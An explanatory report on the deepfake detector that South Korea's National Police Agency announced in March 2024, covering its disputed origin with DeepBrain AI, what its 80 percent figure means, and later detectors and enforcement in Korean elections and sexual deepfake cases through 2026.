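# The South Korean police's deepfake detection software of March 2024

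## What did the police announce in March 2024, and who built the software?

On 5 March 2024 the Korean National Police Agency (KNPA) announced software that judges whether a video is a deepfake. A deepfake is a video, image or sound made or altered with deep learning, the AI methods behind modern image and voice generators, so that it passes for a real recording of a person. The National Office of Investigation (NOI), the KNPA's criminal investigation arm, made the announcement five weeks before South Koreans elected a new National Assembly on 10 April. An officer uploads a suspect clip and within 5 to 10 minutes gets a verdict of real or fake, with a result sheet for use in the investigation. The police gave a detection rate of about 80 percent. News reports from the time don't name the program, so this report calls it "the police detector".

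Accounts differ on who built the software. One newspaper reported that the police had developed it in-house, while a Seoul company announced later that month that it had developed a detector with the police.

### The 90-day ban

The first prominent deepfakes in Korean politics were the candidates' own. During the 2022 presidential campaign, Yoon Suk Yeol and Lee Jae-myung both used AI-generated avatars of themselves to announce pledges and court young voters (The Korea Times, *April 10 elections under threat from AI deepfake manipulation*, 2024). Hostile or misleading uses followed. In May 2022, a doctored clip showed Yoon endorsing a conservative candidate for head of Namhae County, and viewers believed the president had dropped his political neutrality. Before the 2024 election, a YouTube video showed Han Dong-hoon, interim leader of the ruling People Power Party, at a press conference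 likening liberals to gangsters.

The National Assembly responded by banning deepfakes in the run-up to elections. A special committee approved the ban on 5 December 2023, and The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, Deepfakes Like 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol' Banned* presented it as the end of campaign avatars like Yoon's. The full Assembly passed it on 20 December, as Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act. From 90 days before a vote until election day, nobody may produce, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-made sounds, images or videos for campaigning if they are hard to tell from reality. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (roughly $7,500 to $37,400). Before those 90 days, campaigners may use deepfakes but must label them as virtual or face a fine of up to 10 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *From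 Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*.

The ban began on 29 January, the day a supplementary provision set for the law to take effect, as an election official explained in The Asia Business Daily's *Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns from the 29th*. The "90-day" ban therefore ran for a little over ten weeks in its first election. Early reports had given the starting date as 11 January, which was 90 days before 10 April.

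The ban is worded so broadly that it applies even if a clip is true, labelled, or made with the consent of the person shown. Open Net Korea filed a constitutional complaint over this breadth on 1 October 2025. Its *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) argues that the article sweeps in satire, parody and truthful reconstruction, and that the older offence of publishing false facts already covered harmful clips. The National Election Commission (NEC), the constitutional body that runs elections and looks for illegal campaign material, agrees that a label makes no difference inside the 90 days. However, its casebook for the local elections of June 2026, *정치관계법 사례예시집* (2026), exempts plain text, even when a chatbot wrote it, and pictures that a person retouches by hand in an ordinary editing program. The ban can apply once the program's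 AI functions do the work. The government was still enforcing this reading in the spring of 2026, when The Asia Business Daily's *Prime Minister Kim* (2026) reported that the interior minister had called AI campaigning illegal with or without a label.

A detector is clearly useful to the police under this law, because one element of the offence is that AI produced the clip. An officer cannot establish that by checking whether the candidate holds the views expressed in the clip. A person must still judge whether the clip served a campaign and whether people could mistake it for reality.

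### The NEC's 129 violations

The NEC was searching for deepfakes before the police announced anything. On 19 February 2024 it reported that it had found 129 deepfakes that it judged to violate the election law between 29 January and 16 February, or about seven a day. In the same release it announced a task force against deceptive AI content, according to a Korea Herald report carried by The Star. Infosecurity Magazine (2024) says the count ended on 18 February and that 70 NEC staff worked on it. The staff found that most of the material spread on social media and consisted of manipulated videos of opposing candidates that distorted parts of a speech or replaced all of it.

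The 129 violations were not necessarily all attempts to deceive, because the ban also covers honest and labelled deepfakes. The press accounts do not break the total down into videos, still images and sound, which matters because the police tool was announced as a way to examine videos. The count ended more than two weeks before 5 March, so it is evidence of the problem the police faced but not of what their detector could find.

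Nobody seems to have been penalized under the new rules for the 129 items of early 2024. In May 2025, during the next presidential campaign, the NEC took legal action against three people over AI-generated videos and images, some in the format of news broadcasts, according to the OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025). In December 2025 the NEC reported fines of 5 million won each for two people in North Gyeongsang Province, which MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes as the first enforcement case since the rules were enacted. Each fine was half the minimum for breaking the 90-day ban, so the case probably concerned the lesser duty to label.

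### The announcement of 5 March

No KNPA press release has been found, though the police may well have issued one in Korean. The announcement is known from news reports, mainly The Korea Times' *Police develop deepfake detection tool to stamp out AI-driven crimes*, a story from the Yonhap news agency, and The Asia Business Daily's *Election Threat 'Deepfake'... Police Crack Down with Self-Developed Software*. The two reports agree on the main points. The software analyzes videos suspected of being deepfakes, such as face swaps, which put one person's face on another person's body. It was trained on a large collection of Korean faces, whereas earlier tools relied on Western ones. The police planned to use its results to guide investigations, not as direct evidence, and to check them with outside experts in election cases.

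The police presented the software as a tool against deepfake crime in general. They told the newspaper that "if the use of deepfakes is suspected," they would verify quickly with the software and investigate actively. The election made this urgent. In February Jeon Chang-bae, who chairs a Seoul non-profit on AI ethics, had told The Korea Times that he worried most about a clip defaming a candidate that goes up the day before the vote and gets millions of views, leaving the press and the government no time to check it. Accuracy aside, a ten-minute analysis is fast enough for that case.

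It is less clear which other crimes the police planned to use the software against. Yonhap's story mentions fraud and defamation, but only in explaining what people do with deepfakes. The explicit list comes from the company, DeepBrain AI, which said the KNPA planned to use the technology against election crimes, phishing (scams in which the criminal poses as someone the victim trusts) and synthetic sexual exploitation (deepfakes that show a real person in sexual content without consent). By this account, the police already planned in March 2024 to use the detector for more than election crimes. But the account is second-hand, and it appeared sixteen days after the police announcement.

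### "In-house", or DeepBrain AI's?

The claim that the police built the detector themselves rests on the Asia Business Daily. Its headline includes "Self-Developed Software", and its opening sentence describes a program the police "developed in-house", but neither phrase appears in its quotes from the police. Yonhap wrote that the police "have developed" a tool, which doesn't rule out a contractor. Neither report names a company.

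In a release of 21 March, DeepBrain AI (2024) identified itself as the developer, announcing that it had built a customised detector in cooperation with the KNPA. The firm, based in Seoul's Gangnam district, mainly sells AI-generated presenters, which are lifelike artificial people who read out a script on screen. It gave the same figures as the police, from the 5.2 million items of training data to the 5 to 10 minutes of analysis, and drew the same contrast with detectors trained on Western faces. It also said it had designed the software around its avatar product and the data it had accumulated in making artificial humans. Anyone could order the detector through the company's website and use it online without installing a server.

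The matching figures are limited evidence that DeepBrain AI supplied the software, because The Asia Business Daily had printed all of them on 5 March, including the share of Korean data, and a company with a similar product could have copied them. The better evidence is that DeepBrain AI kept making the claim, in firmer words. On 20 September 2024, in a release offering companies and public bodies a free month's trial, DeepBrain AI (2024) stated that it had "supplied" its detector to the KNPA in March. The company's product page, *ディープフェイク 検出ソリューション*, lists the KNPA as a recipient of "active technical support". Falsely claiming the national police as a customer would have been reckless for a firm preparing to go public the following year, and no police denial has come to light.

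The Asia Business Daily's coverage later moved towards the company's version. Early that September, the newspaper interviewed Lee Jung-soo, the director in charge of bringing the detector to market, for *DeepBrain AI Develops Automatic Deepfake Crime Detection Technology*. The article credits the firm's technology with providing the first commercial deepfake detector for government agencies in Korea, and notes under the headline that the KNPA uses it. It does not mention the "in-house" software of March.

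However, these statements come from DeepBrain AI or an interview with its director, and the company had a commercial interest in making them. "Developed in cooperation", "supplied" and "technical support" also describe different relationships. A company can supply a finished product without having developed anything with the police, and one that gives technical support may only be helping them run it.

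DeepBrain AI had the credentials to be a plausible supplier. According to its product page, the science ministry chose it to lead a project on deepfake video data with an AI laboratory at Seoul National University. Its September release lists President Yoon among the well-known people it had worked with in its avatar business, but doesn't specify the work. The firm thus sold both avatars and software for detecting deepfakes. The two businesses fit together because a company that produces synthetic faces has ready examples for training a detector.

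No contract, tender notice or police account of who did what on the software has surfaced. The closest thing to a spending record is the police budget plan for 2025, which The Korea Times' *Police to invest $2 mil. in deepfake detection technology* (2024) reported in September 2024. The plan would have provided 500 million won (about $370,000) to upgrade the detection technology the police already had. It also included 9.1 billion won over three years, 2.7 billion of it in 2025, for a separate project to develop new technology against digital sex crimes. The article names no supplier for either project, and the National Assembly had not yet reviewed the budget.

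DeepBrain AI most likely provided the core of the software, and the police had it adapted to their needs. The police may have contributed data, money, or only a specification. An agency that orders a custom program can reasonably say it developed the program, and a reporter could easily turn that into "in-house". It seems less likely that police engineers wrote the program and the company then marketed it, because the company says it built on its own avatar data and was free to sell the software to anyone within weeks of the announcement.

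Neither the KNPA nor the company has published what the police paid, who owns the model and its training data, or whether the KNPA runs the same version that other customers can buy. The last point matters most in practice, because if the versions are the same, any customer could run the software on videos of known origin and see how often it is right. Otherwise, outsiders can rely only on what the KNPA and the company say about how well it works.

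## How does the detector work, and what does 80 percent mean?

The police described what goes into their detector and what comes out, but said almost nothing about the steps between upload and verdict. The description of those steps comes from a March 2024 release by DeepBrain AI about the product it sells. It applies to the police detector only if the police run that product or something close to it.

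### One analysis, step by step

According to DeepBrain AI, the user uploads a clip, then picks a detection model, the part of the recording to examine and the person to check. The company doesn't explain these choices, but they make sense. A model that spots face swaps well may be poor at spotting fully synthetic faces, and a forger may have altered one speaker for ten seconds of a long debate. Most detectors also need a face to work on. *SoK* (Le, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 51 detectors from the research literature and found that all but six start by cropping the picture to the face.

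The software then analyzes images and video pixel by pixel. The company gives no further detail, so only the general method is known. A neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, looks for traces of forgery within a frame, such as odd skin texture, mismatched lighting or a badly blended edge around the face. Some detectors also compare successive frames, because many generators alter each frame separately and leave small jumps in the movement. Detectors that do this were among the most consistent in tests by Le and colleagues, but neither the police nor DeepBrain AI has said whether the police detector is one of them.

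The software analyzes the frequency, timing and noise of audio. A cloned voice that convinces a listener can still differ from a real recording in how its energy is spread across high and low frequencies. DeepBrain AI offers voice detection as a separate function, and news reports of the police announcement mention only videos and images, so it is unclear whether officers could check a suspicious phone recording in March 2024.

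The software gives its verdict last. The company adds two details that the police did not mention: the type of synthesis and a "modulation rate", which DeepBrain AI's product page calls an alteration rate. The company defines neither term. The rate could be the share of the examined footage that the software classifies as altered, or it could be a confidence score.

An officer would want to know how sure the software is about a particular clip. Detectors generally calculate a score for each video and label it fake if the score passes a threshold. Published descriptions of the result sheet that officers receive don't include such a score. If the sheet has no score, officers can't use it to tell a clip that barely passed the threshold from one that scored far above it.

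The 80 percent figure does not fill this gap because the police were describing the tool's overall performance, which is the same whichever video an officer uploads. The Korea Times reported an "80 percent probability of detecting whether a video is authentic", and Infosecurity Magazine repeated the wording. This wording could easily be misread to mean that a flagged clip is 80 percent likely to be fake.

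### The training data

According to the police, the 5.2 million items of training data came from about 5,400 people. The Asia Business Daily reported that 1 million items (about 19 percent) were Korean and 130,000 (2.5 percent) came from other Asians. Nobody has described the remaining four million items, but they presumably show mostly non-Asian faces. The Korea Times described the 5,400 people as "Koreans and related figures", which makes the data sound more Korean than it is.

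An "item" could be a photograph, a single video frame or a whole clip. The police and the company also haven't published how many items were fake, which programs produced the fakes, or how much of the material was audio.

The best public evidence on why Korean faces might help is *KoDF* (Kwon, You and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 62,166 real and 175,776 fake clips of 403 people, nearly all of them Korean. The team, at the Seoul company MoneyBrain, built it because East Asians were scarce in existing datasets. In an early version of the dataset for a large detection contest backed by Facebook, only 9 percent of the people were East Asian. MoneyBrain paid participants to film themselves and got their written consent. It then made fakes with six programs, of which three swapped faces, one transferred the movements of another person's face, and two made the mouth follow a new soundtrack. Two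 reviewers watched every fake, and the company kept only those that both thought could pass for a real person.

Kwon and colleagues then retrained the contest's winning model on KoDF, on the contest's data, on an older collection called FaceForensics++, and on mixtures of the three. They kept the training sets equal in size. Models trained on one collection did badly on the others, and the model trained only on KoDF did worst. Models trained on mixtures did much better, and adding KoDF to the two foreign collections improved the results again.

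This supports the approach the police described, which was to supplement a larger set of foreign data with Korean data. A purely Korean training set would probably have produced a worse detector. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of ethnicity. The collections also differ in lighting, camera quality and the programs used to make the fakes, and any of these could explain why adding KoDF helped.

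How much the faces matter also depends on the detector's design. CSIRO's *Research reveals major vulnerabilities in deepfake detectors* (2025), a release from Australia's national science agency, describes a detector trained on celebrities that did significantly worse on other people. That detector is an extreme case because it works by checking a person's identity. Le and colleagues found that a detector designed to ignore identity stayed accurate on both celebrities and unknown actors.

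The case for Korean data is more direct for audio. Han Jong-ki, a professor at Sejong University, described a voice detector that relied on speech recognition trained only in English and misjudged 93 percent of genuine voices as fake (박, 2026, *딥페이크 탐지 AI도 '구조적 한계'...보안 판 새로 짜야*, ZDNet Korea). Han concluded that Korea needed its own dataset of cloned voices.

MoneyBrain was very probably DeepBrain AI under an earlier name, though this is an inference. Both are Seoul companies, and Kwon and colleagues built KoDF within a science ministry programme for AI training data, which fits the ministry's deepfake video project that DeepBrain AI says it led.

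Nobody has confirmed that the police detector was trained on KoDF. It would have been an obvious choice, since the dataset is public and the company had probably made it. KoDF would cover about a quarter of the million Korean items if each item is a clip, and could have supplied all of them if each is a frame. A detector trained heavily on KoDF would be best at recognizing fakes made with the forgery programs of 2020, which were no longer the newest by March 2024.

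### What the 80 percent measures

The police called their 80 percent figure a detection rate, which strictly means the share of fakes that a detector catches. The Korea Times' wording suggests accuracy instead, which is the share of all videos, real and fake, that the detector labels correctly. The police have not said which they meant. Neither the police nor DeepBrain AI has published the test videos or the false positive rate, which is the share of real videos that the detector labels fake.

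These omissions make the figure hard to use. A program that labels every video "fake" has a perfect detection rate but can't tell fake videos from real ones. Accuracy can mislead too, because it depends on the mix of videos in the test. FaceForensics++ contains 4,000 fake videos and 1,000 real ones, so the same program would score 80 percent accuracy on it.

This happened when Le and colleagues tested XceptionNet, an older detector, on 1,896 clips from the internet, 1,383 of them fake. At the threshold that gave the best accuracy, it scored 73 percent by calling every clip fake. At its standard threshold it scored 27 percent, the same as a program that called every clip real. Nothing suggests that the police arrived at their figure in this way, but the figure alone isn't enough to rule it out.

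The quality of the test videos also matters. *HiDF* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can recognize the fakes in most of the popular research datasets. A detector that scores 80 percent on clumsy fakes is much less useful than one that scores 80 percent on good ones. DeepBrain AI now claims "over 90%" accuracy on its product page, but the company gives no test set for that number either, so it doesn't show that the software has improved since March 2024.

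### What a verdict is worth

The police have published only one number, so we assume that the detector correctly classifies 80 percent of fakes and 80 percent of real videos. How much an officer can trust a verdict then depends on the base rate, the share of fakes among the videos that officers submit. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 videos.

| Base rate | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | Real videos flagged | "Fake" verdicts that are right | "Real" verdicts that are wrong |
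|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17 percent | 1 percent |
| 50 percent | 400 | 100 | 100 | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| 90 percent | 720 | 180 | 20 | 97 percent | 69 percent |

In the first row there are 50 fakes and 950 real videos. The detector flags 40 of the fakes and a fifth of the real videos, which is 190, so only 40 of the 230 flagged videos are fake. If *b* is the base rate, the share of flagged videos that are fake is 0.8*b* / (0.8*b* + 0.2(1 − *b*)). Under these assumptions, a flagged video is 80 percent likely to be fake only when exactly half of the submitted videos are fake.

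The first row resembles a search through social media, where most clips are genuine. The police's planned use is closer to the last row, because officers would upload clips they already suspected. In that case, a "fake" verdict is nearly always right, but it raises the officer's confidence only from 90 to 97 percent. A "real" verdict shifts the estimate more, raising the chance that the clip is genuine from 10 to 31 percent, but an officer who dropped the case because of it would still be wrong more than two times in three.

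The base rate is unknown, and in an election it could be lower than the police expect, because a candidate's supporters have a reason to report embarrassing but genuine clips as deepfakes.

The missing false positive rate matters just as much. With a detection rate of 80 percent and a base rate of 5 percent, a detector that wrongly flags 5 percent of real videos would be right in 46 percent of its "fake" verdicts. If it wrongly flags half of real videos, that share falls to 8 percent. Both detectors would be consistent with the police announcement. Whatever the 80 percent refers to, the police therefore need to treat results as leads and consult outside experts in election cases, as they plan to do.

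### Fakes the detector has not seen

The police also claimed that their software could detect types of fake that were absent from its training data. This is the most ambitious claim in the announcement, because forgers can switch to a new program whenever one appears. Many researchers have made the same claim about their own detectors, and independent tests have mostly contradicted them.

Le and colleagues, at CSIRO and at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, ran the most thorough of these tests. They picked 16 detectors whose developers had claimed good results on unfamiliar data and had released the trained models. They tested the detectors on two public research datasets, 250 videos whose whole production they controlled (54 real and 196 fake, from seven forgery methods), and the 1,896 clips from the internet.

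Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing yields 50 percent and perfect sorting yields 100. A program can raise its accuracy, but not its AUC, by calling everything fake.

The two best detectors averaged about 98 percent on the controlled videos, but no detector exceeded 70 percent on the internet clips. AltFreezing, one of those two, fell to 60 percent, and XceptionNet got 39 percent, worse than guessing.

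Cho, Le and colleagues (2023) collected the internet clips for *Towards Understanding of Deepfake Videos in the Wild* from YouTube, TikTok, Reddit and Bilibili in early 2023, searching for videos that uploaders had titled as deepfakes. About three quarters of the clips whose forgery program they could identify were made with DeepFaceLab. AltFreezing had scored 95 percent on the controlled DeepFaceLab videos, so unfamiliar programs are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Online videos have often been edited, smoothed and compressed, which can hide the traces that a detector relies on.

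These numbers may not apply directly to the police detector. Cho and colleagues counted only 251 cases in which the fake showed an East Asian face, against 1,463 in which it showed a Caucasian face, so a detector with more Korean training data might do better on Korean clips. The 513 real clips were the opening segments of videos from the same collection and may not resemble ordinary footage. Le and colleagues also left out commercial products, because their makers don't release the models.

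*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors from universities, governments and companies on real political deepfakes collected from social media. Most struggled, so the weakness is not confined to academic prototypes. For still images, *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) created more than 500,000 fakes with recent methods and found that fewer than half of the detectors tested had an AUC above 60 percent. According to 박, a review of 50 methods published by researchers in Dublin in June 2026 found smaller losses, with performance falling by 10 to 20 percent on data unlike the detectors' training material.

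The police detector could be an exception, but the police have offered no evidence that it is. A fair test would use recent Korean clips from social media, made with programs absent from the training data, and would report errors on real and fake videos separately. The police promised to update the software as new forgery techniques appeared, which is more realistic than trying to build a model that can handle every technique in advance. In October 2026 the NOI announced that it was developing a different approach, which examines picture, sound and text together, for example by checking whether a speaker's lips match the voice.

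## How was it used in the 2024 election, and what did later elections use?

The Korea Times reported on the day of the announcement that the police planned to treat the detector's results as leads and, in election cases, to cross-check them with AI experts from universities and companies.

These two rules protect mainly against a wrong "fake" verdict. If the software flags a genuine clip of a candidate, an outside expert may spot the mistake before the case goes further. If the expert misses it, prosecutors still have to prove the forgery by other means.

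A wrong "real" verdict is harder to catch, because if the officer then drops the case, there is no trial where someone could find the mistake. The police have not said whether experts also review clips that the software judged real. Such a review would matter because if nearly all the submitted clips are fake, most "real" verdicts could be wrong.

The rules also offer weak protection in the last days of a campaign, because the 5 to 10 minutes cover only the software and the police gave no time limit for the experts. The police also did not name the experts. If DeepBrain AI was one of the companies, it may have been checking its own product.

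### Searching, deleting and investigating

In Korean elections, the NEC searches for illegal deepfakes and asks platforms to delete them, while the police look for the people who made and spread them. The roles overlap somewhat, since the NEC can report suspects to the police and the police can ask for a clip's removal. The police also watch for election crimes, and they stepped up their monitoring shortly before the 2024 campaign officially opened on 28 March, according to DW's *South Korea battling deepfakes ahead of key election* (2024). By 18 March, the authorities had 401 reports of election crime with 676 suspects, most of them over false information. DW describes the new detector in the same article but doesn't connect it to any of these cases.

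The National Election Commission (NEC) made 388 requests to delete deepfakes during the 2024 election, but nothing links them to the police detector. *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) reported that the Interior Ministry later described the same number as illegal materials "detected" online. If the 388 include the 129 violations that the NEC had found by mid-February, its pace slowed from about seven a day to about five.

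The police have not published how many election videos they ran through the detector in 2024. No prosecution that relied on its results is publicly known, and neither is any error. The lack of known errors is weak evidence that the detector is accurate, because outsiders could find an error only if the police published its verdicts along with what investigators later learned about the same clips.

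### The video of President Yoon

The best-known suspected deepfake of the 2024 campaign turned out to be an edited version of a real speech. In the 46-second clip, President Yoon appeared to confess that he had "ruined our country and made its people suffer." It went viral in February, and some Korean media reported it as a deepfake. On 23 February the Korea Communications Standards Commission, which regulates online content, decided to block it at the police's request. By the next day, The Nation Thailand's *Fake compilation video featuring President Yoon goes viral* (2024) reported that someone had assembled the clip from a television speech Yoon gave as a candidate in February 2022.

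A deepfake detector would have been of little use here, because it detects traces of synthesis, and cutting up genuine footage leaves none in the speaker's face or voice. The correct verdict would have been "real", although Yoon never gave that speech, and an officer who took "real" to mean "honest" would have been misled. Comparing the clip with the 2022 broadcast is a much more reliable way to show that it was edited.

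At most, the detector could have helped the police decide which law applied. According to *Police probe satirical edited video featuring President Yoon* (Yoon Min-sik, 2024), they were reportedly considering a charge under the election act. That act's 90-day ban covers only AI-made material, so it doesn't apply to a spliced recording. But the press had already identified the splice ten days before the police announced their software.

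The police found the maker by tracing the upload. On 8 April, two days before the vote, Seoul's police chief said that a man in his fifties who worked for a political party had admitted making the video. The chief would not name the party (The Korea Times' *Police book man in his 50s for creating fabricated video of Yoon* (2024)). The police also identified nine people suspected of spreading the video, and treated all ten as defamation suspects (The Asia Business Daily's *Police Detain 10 Individuals*). In November 2024 they referred the maker and four others to prosecutors for defamation, and five more were cleared (The Asia Business Daily's *Police Send Producer of 'Fake Video Splicing President Yoon' to Prosecutors*).

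Detection software can't determine whether a clip is satire, and people also disputed whether this one deserved a police investigation at all. Its title described it as a "fictionalized" confession, and critics quoted by the South China Morning Post accused the government of stifling free speech. The president's office replied that copies without the label were circulating.

### The forensic laboratory's model

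For the presidential election of 3 June 2025, the NEC used a detector from the National Forensic Service (NFS), the state forensic laboratory. The model is called Aegis, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's election watchdog introduces AI solution to detect deepfake videos* (2025). NEC staff first watched and listened to a suspect video. If they couldn't tell whether it was fake, they ran it through Aegis or a similar program, and AI experts then made a judgment. An NEC official said that staff used mainly Aegis, because of its accuracy, but cross-checked its results with other models. The official did not name those models, so it is unclear whether the police detector was one of them.

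The NFS built Aegis with the Korea Electronics Technology Institute in a research project that began in April 2024. The Korean National Police University, the technical university KAIST, the face and voice generation company Cleon and the film company Wysiwyg Studios also took part. The developers wanted it to recognize the output of diffusion models, which create a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Older generators, which train two networks against each other, tend to leave more visible distortions, and a detector that has learned only those distortions can miss newer fakes.

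In July 2025 the Interior Ministry published results for its "AI Deepfake Analysis Model", which it had developed with the NFS and completed that April. The training data contained about 2.31 million items, taken from public datasets and material the developers made themselves. Financial News' *AI to Block Deepfakes... Completion of Detection Model Development* (2025) lists 690,000 videos and 1.62 million audio recordings. For each file, the model estimates the probability of synthesis and shows how the degree of manipulation varies over the recording. This is more information than the police have described in their own software's result sheet.

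The ministry also published a count of cases, which the police never did for their detector in 2024. In May and June 2025 the NFS used the model on 60 pieces of evidence in 15 cases for the police and other investigators. Thirteen cases concerned presidential candidates and two were digital sex crimes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfakes Tracked by AI... Government Develops Analysis Model*. In one election case, the NFS found small discrepancies in a candidate's voice and told investigators that the video was a deepfake. The ministry called all the analyses successful but did not say how many files were fake or how anyone had checked the verdicts.

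The requests make sense given the police's own rule. If results from their detector can't serve as evidence, the police need a forensic finding from elsewhere when a case depends on whether AI made the clip. The ministry said it had built its model because investigators lacked detection technology, even though the police had announced theirs almost 17 months earlier. The ministry had an interest in making its model look necessary, but the remark suggests that the police detector had not solved the problem.

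The NEC's deletion requests rose from 388 in 2024 to 10,510 in the 2025 election. The increase could reflect more deepfakes, more thorough searching, or both. The ministry said that sharing its model with the NEC had contributed to finding and deleting more than 10,000 items. The model did not necessarily find all of them, since NEC staff used software only on videos they could not judge by eye.

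### Is Aegis the Interior Ministry's model?

Nobody has publicly connected the two names. Press reports of the ministry's announcements don't mention Aegis, and Korea JoongAng Daily's articles on Aegis don't mention the ministry. The partners also differ. The ministry presents its model as joint work with the NFS, while the electronics institute organized the Aegis project.

Still, we think the ministry's model and Aegis are likely the same model or two versions of it. Both come from the NFS, both were ready in April 2025, and the NEC used both in the same election. A laboratory with one detection team would have little reason to build two detectors at once, and each partner would naturally announce the result as its own. But the evidence doesn't rule out two separate models, so we can attribute the 2.31 million training items and the 15 cases with certainty only to the ministry's model,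 and the list of research partners only to Aegis.

### The local elections of June 2026

The ministry presented an improved version in March 2026, three months before the local elections. It analyzes the whole video as well as specific areas such as the face, whereas earlier tools concentrated on the face. The accuracy of a single model had risen from 76 to 92 percent, according to Digital Today (2026), and combining several models raised it to 97 percent. The ministry had taken the five best entries from a December 2025 competition among 268 teams.

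If the 76 percent figure is for the version the NEC used in 2025, that version scored slightly below the police's 80 percent, but the comparison means little without a common test. The ministry published no false positive rate with the new numbers. If only 5 percent of the videos examined were fake, even a detector that correctly classified 92 percent of both fakes and real videos would be wrong in more than six out of ten of its "fake" verdicts.

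A case outside politics illustrates how difficult detection can be. In May 2026, Seoul police said that AI had produced a voice file used to make allegations about the actor Kim Soo-hyun. The previous November, the NFS had been unable to determine whether the file was AI-generated, according to a Chosun Ilbo report cited in The Korea Times' *Voice file, messages involving actor Kim Soo-hyun, Kim Sae-ron manipulated by AI* (2026).

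The NEC used Aegis again in 2026, along with a team of about 440 people. In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), an official said staff were "increasingly dependent" on the program because they could no longer identify many videos by eye. The official also said deepfakes were hard to find in private group chats, such as those on the messaging app KakaoTalk. A more accurate detector would not solve this problem, because someone has to submit a clip before the software can check it.

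By 20 May the NEC had requested 8,832 deletions, issued 32 warnings, filed two criminal complaints and asked for one investigation. A week later deletion requests had reached 10,319, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*, and officials expected them to pass the 2025 total.

Far fewer cases became police investigations. The police figures for 2025 and 2026 come from 최 (2026), in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*.

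| Election | NEC deletion requests | People police investigated over deepfakes | People police referred to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Assembly, April 2024 | 388 | No published figure | No published figure |
| President, June 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May | 87 | 26 |

In 2026 the police referred about 30 percent of their deepfake suspects, close to the 32 percent for election suspects overall. In 2025 they had referred only 12 percent, but there were just 26 suspects, so a few cases could change the percentage a lot. Only 87 of the 8,192 people the police investigated over the local elections were deepfake suspects. The Asia Business Daily's *From Deepfakes to Assault* gave an earlier count of 51 people in 32 deepfake cases up to election day. Sixteen of the cases involved video, fifteen still images and one a voice.

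Neither set of figures identifies the software that officers used. In August 2026, the police credited deepfake detection software with helping them catch 419 people since January, according to 조's *경찰, '딥페이크 탐지' 기술 활용 419명 검거·17명 구속* (2026). That total is for deepfake crime over seven months, not for election cases. The software was probably the detector of March 2024 or an update of it, because the police did not expect to finish its planned successor until December 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Police to develop deepfake detection system* (2025). They could also send election clips to the NFS, as they had in 2025. How often they used the software or the NFS in the 2026 election is not public.

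The first complaint under the election act's rule against spreading false information with deepfakes led to a conviction, which the court announced in December 2026. A man who hoped to run for mayor of Ulsan's Nam District had posted a fake news report saying that TIME magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district. AI had generated the newsreader's face and voice. The National Election Commission reported him to the police on 9 February, before that year's 90-day ban began, and the Ulsan District Court fined him 2 million won. Investigators may have used a detector to confirm that AI made the video, but they could establish that the story was false by asking the magazine.

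## How have the police used it against sexual deepfakes?

In August 2024, five months after the police announced their detector, South Koreans learned of a network of Telegram chat rooms where users shared sexual deepfakes of people they knew. Users often set up the rooms within schools and universities, and the images showed female students and staff, according to The Star's *South Korean police to invest millions to prevent deepfakes* (2024). 백미연 and 박보람 (2025), in *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제*, trace the crisis from a case at Seoul National University in the first half of 2024 to one at Inha University in August, and then to groups of pupils in schools.

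ABC News' *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* reported that many women and girls removed their photos from social media and thousands of young women protested. The police received 793 reports of deepfake crimes from 2021 to July 2024, but only 16 people were arrested and prosecuted, according to police figures in The Star's report.

### The crackdown and the new law

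The police began a crackdown on 28 August 2024. By 31 March 2025 they had arrested 963 people and detained 59 of them, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 963 for Deepfake Sexual Crimes*. Teenagers made up 669 of those arrested, including 72 who were too young to prosecute. 설's *Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* reports that the police had arrested 267 people in the part of 2024 before the crackdown, so the monthly rate of arrests rose about fourfold.

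The law also changed during the crackdown. Until October 2024, prosecutors had to prove that a person who made a sexual deepfake intended to distribute it. An amendment that month removed this requirement and made it a crime to possess or view such material, according to Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*. The police could now charge more people, so the rise in arrests can't be due to better detective work alone.

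Telegram began cooperating with the police in the same month. The police credited this cooperation with helping them catch the leader of a group called the "vigilantes" in January 2025. In another case, Incheon police arrested 15 people over Telegram channels that identified victims by name and university and distributed about 270 deepfakes. Press accounts of these cases don't mention the detector.

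When the NOI published the results of the crackdown in April 2025, it mentioned its detection software only to say that it was improving it. 설 described the software as "internally developed", repeating the March 2024 claim that it was made in-house and again leaving out DeepBrain AI.

### What the 1,636 investigations could be

In November 2025 the police reported on a longer campaign against all digital sexual violence. In the year to October they recorded 1,827 sexual deepfake offences, solved 1,462 of them and arrested 1,438 people. Moon listed detection software among the methods they had used, alongside undercover work and cooperation with platforms, but the police did not say how often officers had used the software. According to Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025), the police promised to improve it during their next crackdown, which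 was to run until 31 October 2026.

In August 2026, ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown* reported that the police had used their detector in 1,636 investigations since its launch. ThreatCluster is a news aggregator, and the piece summarizes an article in the Seoul Economic Daily. It gives the same number of training items, 5.2 million, as the police did in March 2024, so it almost certainly refers to the same detector or an updated version. Neither the original article nor a police release containing the 1,636 figure has been found.

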